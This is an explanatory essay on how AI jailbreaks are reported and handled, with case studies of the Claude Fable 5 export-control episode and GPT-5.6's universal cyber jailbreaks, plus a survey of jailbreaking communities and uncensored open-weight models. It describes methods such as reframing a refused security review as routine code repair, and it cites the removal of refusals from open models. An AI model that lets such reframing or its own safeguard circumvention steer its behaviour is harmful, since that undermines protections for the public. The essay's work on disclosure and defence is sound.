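*Whisper Leak* (2025), a later disclosure, produced a better record, though for a different kind of flaw. It studied a side channel, which is a way to infer private information from the traces a system gives off, such as the size and timing of encrypted messages. The researchers notified 28 AI providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it. Several never answered despite repeated reminders, even though the flaw was well defined and the researchers had five months and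 help from Microsoft's security team. A finder who waits for every vendor to reply may therefore never publish.

### Ways to reach every affected developer

*Policy Pulse* calls a universal jailbreak that works across companies a coordination problem, not a single-vendor bug. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, has the most detailed plan for solving it. Two of the 34, Longpre and Appel, explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) that many researchers report a flaw to nobody, or to only one of the developers it affects.

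They propose a standard report form covering the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and how often the bad output appears. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone involved in the repair, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and help handle requests to extend it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients could subscribe to tags, so that Meta might receive every report marked "Llama 3.3" and a government agency every report marked as a cybersecurity risk.

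FLARE-AI, released on July 1, 2026, puts part of this plan into practice. It is a free, open-source website that turns one set of answers into a standard report and suggests who should receive it. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three of those allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Recipients told them it is critical to know whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this on their forms. FLARE-AI requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that someone warning a dozen organizations separately might need a day or more to fill in all the forms.

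A report can go from FLARE-AI to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating disclosures. CERT/CC staff review it and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes like VU#667211. At its release, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. It solves the problem of finding the right recipients, but it can't make them agree on a repair or a publication date.

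Developers can also share information with each other privately. In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses. Sharing is voluntary, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the subjects covered. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the forum's *Progress Update*, which gives no figures for how many or how quickly. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Both accounts could be true, because outsiders wouldn't see confidential exchanges.

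The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), named its six members in testimony to the US Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These members make five of the eight services in VU#667211. DeepSeek, Mistral and X, which make the other three, would have learned nothing through this agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, but an outside finder still has no way to start the sharing process or to learn whether it happened.

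The US government ordered its own clearinghouse in June 2026, but for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury leads it and companies take part voluntarily, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. It would cover a flaw that a jailbroken model finds in a web browser, but apparently not the jailbreak itself.

### Would a jailbreak clearinghouse work?

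Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to take over most of the finder's decisions. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had verified, and grade the reports with the help of outside specialists. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty, and release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them. If it had existed in 2025, X would presumably have heard about Inception on the same day as OpenAI.

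The participating developers would pay for the bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't settle who would pay for the staff, and specialists who can grade dangerous biology or hacking output are expensive. If each developer paid only for confirmed jailbreaks of its own models, it would save money whenever the graders rejected a report, which would recreate the conflict of interest. An annual fee based on revenue would be safer, with the clearinghouse deciding how to spend it. Governments could pay instead, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA does for CERT/CC's notes. But a developer in China may be reluctant to send details of its weaknesses to a US-funded organization, and an agency can lose its budget.

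The clearinghouse would also be an obvious target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting unpatched flaws in one place attracts attackers, and they designed FLARE-AI so that it doesn't store reports centrally. A clearinghouse would find it harder to avoid storing reports, because graders have to read the prompt and the output. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearinghouse host shared data for training classifiers, which would mean keeping many attacks for a long time.

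It could reduce the danger by deleting harmful answers after grading, encrypting each prompt so that only the affected developers can open it, and keeping only the severity, the dates and the results of retests in its main database. The shared training data would need separate and stricter protection. 0DIN and the large developers already hold similar collections, so the danger isn't new, but a thief would get more from a collection that covered every company.

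Notifying more people raises the risk of a leak. Suppose eight companies and two agencies each let ten people see a prompt, and each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. That may be acceptable if the alternative is leaving seven companies unaware of the problem, but it is also a reason to send most recipients only the method and a few examples, and to keep the full answers with the graders.

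Checking identities makes leaks and false reports less likely, but it would turn away people who work only under a pseudonym. FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports. A clearinghouse could also accept them, and reserve bounties and shared data for people whose identities it has checked.

The hardest question is why a developer would agree to any of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers would hear about more jailbreaks before somebody misused them, learn from one another's fixes, and be surprised less often by press reports. But a Forum member can already get some of these benefits privately, without published statistics on how slowly it fixes problems. The first company to join would look worse than rivals that published nothing. A company might also worry that an independent severity rating would help someone sue it.

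Conditional promises could solve the problem of going first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to promise to adopt a shared severity scale if their competitors do, and the same approach could work for the clearinghouse. Large customers could help by buying only from companies that take part.

The clearinghouse would also have some power over companies that stayed out. Without a developer's consent, it could receive a report about the developer's model, tell the developer privately, and announce after the embargo that the jailbreak existed and that the company hadn't replied. CERT/CC did much the same in VU#667211 when six vendors provided no statement. A developer that took part could contest a rating with evidence instead of reading it in the news. This only works if researchers can test the model without losing their accounts or being sued, so a clearinghouse would need developers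 to offer safe harbors before it could put much pressure on the ones that refuse to join.

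## A jailbreak report that reached the government: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon took a jailbreak report about Claude Fable 5 to the White House, with no independent clearinghouse to rate it first. Less than a day later the US government restricted the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next three days, relying mostly on unnamed people on both sides. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection. On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described jailbreaking the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

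Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had no obvious reason to want Fable 5 withdrawn. It said publicly only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure requires. But the calls began only two days after the model's release, so Anthropic probably had very little time to respond.

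On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that it didn't describe. A letter sent at 5:21 p.m. placed both models under export controls and barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

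The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. CNAS calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

Pliny the Liberator had also claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch, but Anthropic's own account traces the order to the Amazon report.

### What the Amazon report showed

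Before the order arrived, Anthropic had sent the report to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer, for her opinion. She describes the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly cataloged flaws and wrote new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but complied when asked to do ordinary repair work on it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

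The exploit code that Anthropic mentions in its account may well be one of these scripts. A script that tests a repair normally has to trigger the flaw in the old code but not in the new code, so it also demonstrates the flaw.

When Anthropic gave the other tasks to weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is good evidence that an attacker could already get everything in the report elsewhere.

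The experiment is weaker evidence about what the technique could have done with harder code. The flaws it used were either already public or planted by the researchers, and a strong model does no better than a weak one on easy problems. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. Someone who used the same technique on unfamiliar code might have found flaws that the weaker models would miss. In its account, Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but doesn't mention a test on harder code. The lack of such a test is probably the best argument for the government's alarm.

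### The argument over the order

The government's stated concern was broader. According to ITWeb's *Fix this code* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in Russia, China and other countries might use the models. Anthropic already blocked access from adversary countries, though an intelligence service could presumably get an account in another country.

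Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level.

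In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. That is a fair complaint about the process, but the company had already read what it believed to be the underlying report, judged the finding minor and left the model running. Its main objection was that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

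Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. She considers finding a bug, repairing it and testing the repair the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. Willison quoted her objection to the repair. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" in language so broad that it covered vulnerability disclosure and emergency response. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

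Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reader, and she thought she was the only outside expert who had seen the report, so other specialists couldn't check her interpretation at the time. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in a similar way. But by Moussouris's account, her fellow signers had not read the report. Their letter therefore provides little evidence about this particular finding, though it is useful evidence of what security teams do with AI every day.

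Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had earlier named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after public disputes over military and surveillance uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and asked whether security was the real reason. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser quoted by the law firm Steptoe, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" or extreme hawkishness. An unnamed source had told Axios that consulting Moussouris made matters worse because officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". None of this proves that politics caused the order, and officials with no grudge might also have acted after a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. But it is hard to trust a technical review when the reviewer's supposed party affiliation becomes an issue.

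### The review and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the evidence together. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained the new classifier, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If its researchers thought the original safeguards were that strong, the Amazon report hadn't revealed a general weakness, and the new classifier wasn't what made the model safe enough to sell. But only Anthropic has described this verdict, and even the strongest safeguards in the industry can be too weak for an unusually capable model.

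Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, share new safeguards for testing, set aside computing power for government research, and notify officials of significant jailbreaks. The argument over how much the safeguards hinder defenders continued after Fable 5's return. In July, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

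### GPT-5.6, a month later

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a different process. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited access to about 20 organizations approved by the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the restrictions on July 8, though a White House official disputed that it had given any clearance and said none was necessary. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9.

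The same day, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) disclosed that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some worked for developing exploits as well as finding vulnerabilities, apparently without reducing the model's skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, and UK AISI then found more. UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks after the release.

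UK AISI's privileged access let it read the safety monitor's reasoning, see the exact wording of the policy and watch how the classifiers labeled each attempt. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, thought outsiders could still find the jailbreaks, but more slowly, and called the difference an open question. OpenAI's best automated universal jailbreak at first got the model to solve 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the safeguards on, and 0% after repairs. With the same prompt and blocking turned off, the model solved 83%. Those figures show that OpenAI can stop an attack it knows about, which is consistent with UK AISI's repeated successes.

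People who follow AI policy noticed the contrast. *OpenAI’s latest AI model likely has similar cyber vulnerabilities* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) quotes the researcher Lennart Heim's joke that it was a "good thing amazon didn't report this one to the white house", and a former policy adviser who worried that the US was holding companies to inconsistent standards.

### What rule would explain both outcomes?

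A rule based on jailbreak severity would have produced the opposite result. The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's removal from the market was narrow, as far as anyone has shown, while those found in GPT-5.6 were universal and covered actual attacks.

A rule based on the model's capability does better. Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that UK AISI uses to test hacking skills, while GPT-5.6 completed one. An official who cared mainly about the worst a model could do if its safeguards failed might reasonably have treated the two differently. But the gap is small, and the government evidently worried about GPT-5.6 too, since it asked OpenAI to limit the release. Such a rule would also make the Amazon report almost irrelevant, because everyone knew before June 9 that Fable 5 ran on the Mythos model and that someone would eventually find a jailbreak.

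The developers' responses differed more clearly. OpenAI learned of the jailbreaks before the public release, blocked the reported ones and accepted a delay. Anthropic's model was already public, and the company declined to withdraw it when officials asked. Both cases fit a rule that a developer of a very capable model must fix a reported jailbreak, or pause access, as soon as the government is worried about it. That rule matches what the unnamed source told Axios, and CNAS describes the sequence the same way.

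That rule has some merit, because a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own emergency. But it gives companies a lot of credit for blocking individual prompts. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, told Forlini and Kahn that such patches stop specific attacks but not the whole category. The response to a jailbreak also depends on whom the finder happens to tell. UK AISI reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI, which put them in a technical document, while Amazon's chief executive spoke to the White House.

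Two cases are too few to rule out favoritism, or the possibility that the government was improvising and had learned something by July. Anthropic had no rule it could look up on June 11. The GPT-5.6 case supports the company's warning about applying the June standard to everyone, since that standard would have kept OpenAI's model off the market too.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump had signed an order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and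 could help choose those partners.

The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. That explains why the White House official was careful to deny having approved GPT-5.6. The provision didn't protect Anthropic, because the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", since companies would not want to cross the White House after seeing what happened.

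The order also created the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House announced the clearinghouse's launch on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) says the clearinghouse has begun to take in and prioritize vulnerabilities from across industries and to coordinate the scans that verify them. *Policy Pulse* reports that a few days before the announcement, HackerOne's Ilona Cohen warned that it could turn into a committee that collects information and stalls "when it gets to the hard part". The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, so there would still be no official place to send a report like Amazon's.

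### What CNAS recommends

CNAS published its advice on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It recommended that CAISI and the NSA meet model developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. It also recommended that the two agencies run a standing process to receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them and decide what to make public. The agencies would rate each jailbreak on four axes, and the government would match its response to the rating, from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access.

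The axes overlap with those in Anthropic's draft framework, but CNAS adds "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. CNAS doesn't apply its axes to the two cases. A rough attempt, using what the companies and Moussouris have published, looks like this:

| Axis | Amazon's finding in Fable 5 | UK AISI's findings in GPT-5.6 |
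|---|---|---|
| Universality (range of requests) | Narrow | Universal within cybersecurity |
| Depth (length and independence of the work) | Several requests, with manual steps in between | Long tasks carried out as an agent |
| Unlocks (danger of the output) | Flaws and a demonstration that weaker models could match | Vulnerability discovery and exploit development |
| Diffusion (who could obtain it) | Ordinary-sounding requests that others could easily try | One expert team with privileged access |

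GPT-5.6 rates worse on every axis except diffusion. An official with this table in June would have had good reason to ask Anthropic for a fix but little reason to cut off public access, at least without tests on harder code. Those tests are the most useful part of the proposal. Reproducing a jailbreak and trying it on other companies' models might take several days, and the government acted in less than one. The government might not be able to wait if a finding were truly dangerous, so the process would need a temporary measure, such as a short pause with a fixed end date while the tests run.

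CNAS leaves the final decision with the government. A good rating wouldn't have forced officials to lift the order, but they would have had to explain why they were ignoring it.

### Does a jailbreak trigger a reporting duty?

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, after California and New York had passed similar legislation in 2025.

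A jailbreak alone isn't one of the four kinds of incident the Act recognizes. Two kinds, theft of or tampering with a model's files and loss of control over a model, count only if someone is injured or killed. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The fourth requires no injury, but it covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, not a user who deceives a model to jailbreak it.

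So neither Amazon's report nor UK AISI's universal jailbreaks would have triggered the 72-hour deadline. Even a disastrous cyberattack using a jailbroken model might not, because the catastrophic-risk definition covers cyberattacks that a model conducts with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack in which a criminal directed each step could arguably fall outside it. The definition covers expert help with a biological weapon without that condition, but again only once the harm has happened.

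This is a defensible choice for an incident law. Developers receive many jailbreak reports, and an emergency agency in Illinois couldn't do much with most of them. But the choice means the state would learn about a universal biological jailbreak only after a catastrophe, unless the developer or someone else volunteered the information.

Other parts of the Act may indirectly reveal some jailbreaks. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and no developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages such risks. A company that advertised its biological safeguards while hiding a jailbreak that defeated them could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Annual outside audits should also help. Digital Policy Alert says the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until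 2028.

Anthropic's promise to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks therefore goes further than the Illinois law. But the promise is voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

### What researchers now know

Before June 2026, a researcher who reported a jailbreak could expect thanks, silence or an argument about its severity. People who test these models now know that a report can lead to a model being taken off the market within a day. No published study has measured how this has changed researchers' behavior.

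The possibility that a jailbreak report will reach the government may have some good effects. It gives developers a strong reason to answer reports they might otherwise ignore. Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak program and began setting up round-the-clock monitoring right after the suspension. Many jailbreak finders choose, for good reasons, not to threaten publication, and they now have another way to press for a fix.

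People who report jailbreaks have gained very unequal access to government. Jassy could get the White House on the phone, unlike the programmer in Leeds. Companies with such access may also compete with the developer they are reporting, which would give them a motive to exaggerate. The five other companies that called officials about Fable 5 remain unnamed, so outsiders can't check them for such conflicts.

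A careful researcher who finds a minor jailbreak in a model that hospitals and security teams rely on might also keep quiet to avoid causing another shutdown, or might leave the most alarming example out of the report. Developers could become more selective about who tests their models and, after what officials said about Moussouris, slower to show a report to an independent expert. UK AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 is more reassuring, because the model stayed available after UK AISI reported far worse findings to OpenAI and OpenAI published a summary.

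Researchers can make a jailbreak report harder for officials to misread. Besides the prompt and the success rate, it should state which weaker models can do the same thing, whether the test code contained known or new flaws, and how much of the work a person did by hand. Officials needed Anthropic's comparison with weaker models on June 12, but Anthropic didn't publish it until June 30, the day the government lifted the controls.

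## Who the jailbreaking communities are and what they want

Many ordinary users have tried to get past a chatbot's refusal. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter of them, or about two-thirds of those who had ever been refused, had tried to get the answer anyway. Those who tried were about equally likely to say they did it for fun, to test the limits or to find specific information.

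The survey dates from mid-2024, and its definition of jailbreaking is broad enough to include people who only reworded a request. One respondent was writing a book and had trouble with a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this activity better than "jailbreaking" does.

Far fewer people jailbreak models as a hobby, for a cause or for a living. They want different things, so the case for tolerating them varies.

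| Group | What they want | Case for tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists on forums and Discord | Fun, a challenge, company | Good while the output stays on their own screens; weaker once they post a working prompt |
| Prompt collectors | A library of prompts that work | Good for prompts that no longer work, which help researchers; poor for the rest |
| Role-play and adult-fiction users | Stories that the model declines to write | Strong when the characters are invented adults |
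| Blocked professionals | To finish legitimate work | Strong, though verified access would suit them better |
| Opponents of corporate control | Information that no company has filtered | Strong for politics or sex; very weak for weapons |
| Reputation seekers | Followers, credit, a job | Depends on whether they tell the developer before the public |
| Criminals | Money, or power over a victim | None |

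Many people fit more than one row. Prompts also pass easily from one group to another, so a criminal can use a prompt that someone wrote for fun.

### Curiosity, fun and credit

The most detailed evidence on motives is *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, an interview study by Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023). In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, they interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, for almost an hour each on average. They began with the people who posted most about these attacks online and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included people who worked at Microsoft, Google or a university, and one who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

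Most of the 28 did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another would get caught up for an hour or two in a question they hadn't really meant to ask. Many were also worried about what the technology might do. One wanted the public to see that the safeguards fail against a clever opponent, because OpenAI's chief executive seemed to think he had AI under control.

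Others stood to gain money or recognition. The professional red teamers were paid, and one participant hoped to be hired to do the same work. Several mentioned the social credit. About 100,000 people saw one participant's post of a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but their only evidence was what participants told them in recorded video calls, and a criminal would have been unlikely to agree to one. They also treat the absence of malice as part of what "red teaming" means, so the finding is partly built into the definition.

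One participant suggested judging these cases by whether the output affects anyone other than the user, which may work better than asking about motives. By that standard, a rude reply that only the user sees is no big deal. The test helps to separate someone writing a gory story from someone sending scam e-mails. It doesn't settle what to do about hobbyists who post their prompts, because a prompt can reach thousands of people even if only one person saw the rude answer it produced.

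### Forums and prompt collections

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest early study of what jailbreaking communities post. It covers 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, on Discord (a chat platform divided into communities called servers), on websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The researchers identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly from the labels users had given them.

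The 1,405 prompts came from 803 accounts, and 79% of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once. Only 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. The study's "131 jailbreak communities" are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people.

Five of the prompts worked at least 95% of the time on both of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. Those rates overstate the prompts' effect because the test questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign e-mails, many of which the models would answer without a jailbreak. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time.

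The audience has grown since then. Reddit's main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 13,500 members in the study by Shen and colleagues and about 141,000 in *Dark LLMs* (2025). Most posted jailbreaks probably fail. In *PrompTrend* (2025), 43% of jailbreaks were first seen on Discord, but attacks from Discord succeeded only 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. The 95% in the earlier study was for the best prompts on older models, so comparing it with these averages would greatly exaggerate how much models' resistance has improved.

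*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) provides some independent evidence of improvement. Across more than two million conversations, some of them from jailbreaking communities, toxic answers became less common over time, and jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chat.

Some people in jailbreaking communities collect prompts that others write. From early 2023 to 2024, the website JailbreakChat briefly checked prompts submitted by users, published them and ranked them by votes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) explains that voters could change their votes at any time, so the ranking roughly reflected how well each prompt had kept working.

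Such a library is useful to defenders. Academics studied JailbreakChat's prompts, and a professional red teamer told Inie and colleagues that the red team had started building its tools by doing what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing. But a ranking that puts the working prompts at the top is at least as useful to attackers, who would otherwise have to try dozens of prompts that don't work.

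### Fiction writers and blocked professionals

People who want adult fiction or role-play are hard to count because they have little reason to announce it. Some evidence comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, a security company that also tested Fable 5's safeguards. The company searched GitHub for applications that use models whose refusals somebody has removed. Of the 1,643 it found, 92 were for sexual role-play or stories. Most looked like small personal projects, with an average of fewer than four "stars", which GitHub users give to projects they like.

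A developer can't easily tell these users from the others by their prompts. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories. A filter strict about jailbreak prompts will therefore annoy many people who only want a game or a story.

The case for tolerance does not extend to content involving real people or children. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, quotes a 2023 advertisement for fake nude pictures of "any girl" at a dollar each. It also cites research that found child abusers retraining AI models to get around restrictions. A novelist whose chatbot refuses to write a sex scene has little in common with the advertiser or the abusers, even if the same safeguard blocks all three.

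Collections of public prompts probably undercount professionals too. A security engineer whose model refuses to look at malware wants to finish the job, and posting the prompt that worked would only help the model's developer or a criminal. Jailbreaks also suit professionals poorly because they may stop working in the middle of a project, and some professionals have probably moved to models without refusals. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools built on such models, but it couldn't tell whether most of the applications in its sample had a legitimate purpose.

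A few purposes don't fit any of the groups. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses social media users who try to jailbreak accounts they suspect are bots, to expose them. It presents this as a way for citizens to resist misinformation and calm online conflicts. One of its examples is a widely shared but unverified screenshot in which a supposed Russian propaganda account reveals that it is a bot.

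### Pliny the Liberator and BASI

Pliny the Liberator, whose Fable 5 claim Anthropic disputed, is known for announcing jailbreaks on the day a model comes out. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024. At 2:29 p.m., Pliny posted a prompt on X that got past the model's restrictions, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it. Pliny also publishes a library of prompts called Libertas.

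Pliny appears with John V, who co-founded the Discord server BASI, in *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. According to the episode's description, BASI has 40,000 members, and a separate group, BT6, has 28 members who call themselves white-hat hackers. The BASI figure comes from promotional text and presumably counts everyone who joined and didn't leave. If BASI is like the forums of 2023, a few regulars write most of the prompts.

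Pliny and John V talk about "liberation" and object to companies that "lobotomize" models in the name of safety. They consider much of what developers do security theater and want attention to move from the model to the whole system around it. They also want test results to be public, and the episode's description gives their policy as "if you can't open-source the data, we're not interested".

The demand for openness has some merit, because outsiders learn little from bounties with broad NDAs. The argument about securing the surrounding system holds only for some products. If an airline limits the refunds its chatbot can issue, a jailbreak costs it very little. But if a model explains how to make a pathogen, the answer itself is harmful, so there is no surrounding system to secure.

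Other people share Pliny's dislike of corporate control but don't want to publish jailbreaks. They object that a handful of companies decide what hundreds of millions of adults may ask about. This objection is reasonable for questions about politics, sex or the risks of a drug that somebody will take regardless. It is hard to extend to chemical weapons, and Pliny's decision to withhold a jailbreak in July 2026 suggests that even a committed opponent of restrictions sees some limit.

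### Customs

Jailbreakers and white-hat hackers largely agree about credit. Participants in the interview study were scrupulous about crediting others, and one who had written a popular post about jailbreaks was anxious to make clear that most of the examples were other people's. Jailbreakers get their own credit through replies and followers, rather than in a vendor's security notice as white hats do.

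They differ more over sharing. Jailbreakers post half-finished ideas in group chats and in public without first reporting them privately, and other people improve them. One participant compared this to improvised theater. Developers read the same posts, so they find out at the same time as everyone else. Only one participant mentioned being criticized for publishing jailbreaks, and that had happened once.

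Speed matters much more to jailbreakers. Their prompts may stop working within days, and somebody else may post a similar one first, so a person who waits 90 days could easily get no credit. This especially puts pressure on people who want a reputation, since those who only want to amuse friends lose nothing by waiting.

Both groups keep secrets. An embargo gives the vendor time to fix the flaw, whereas Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to post certain prompts in public, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. That kind of secrecy slows copying by outsiders, but it also delays the fix.

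White hats also write down the steps needed to reproduce a flaw. Most participants in the interview study had no system for this and kept their results in scattered notes and screenshots. Screenshots may be enough to impress other hobbyists, but they make poor reports. Many participants thought they should keep better records.

Jailbreakers seem to decide mostly for themselves which subjects are off limits. The participants said they had no interest in harming anyone or breaking the law, but some also described games in which the aim was to get a model to explain how to cook methamphetamine or raise the dead. The players valued success with absurd and dangerous requests in much the same way. White-hat rules are stricter because testers are supposed to stop once they have shown that a flaw is real.

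### Models that nobody can recall

People who download an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that users can trivially disable filters the developer adds around the model, so these offer even less protection. It also lists benefits of open models, including safety research and less concentrated power.

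10a Labs searched Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, for uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had removed the refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies suited to ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts and its 936 uploads have since disappeared from the site, but other people's copies remain.

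Removing a model's refusals used to require a working knowledge of its internals. In late 2025 a free program automated the job, and the number of new models with refusals removed rose from about 89 to 338 a month. These counts are approximate because 10a Labs had an AI model sort the uploads and didn't measure its error rate.

Coordinated disclosure helps little here because the developer can't fix the copies people already have, though it may build its next model differently.

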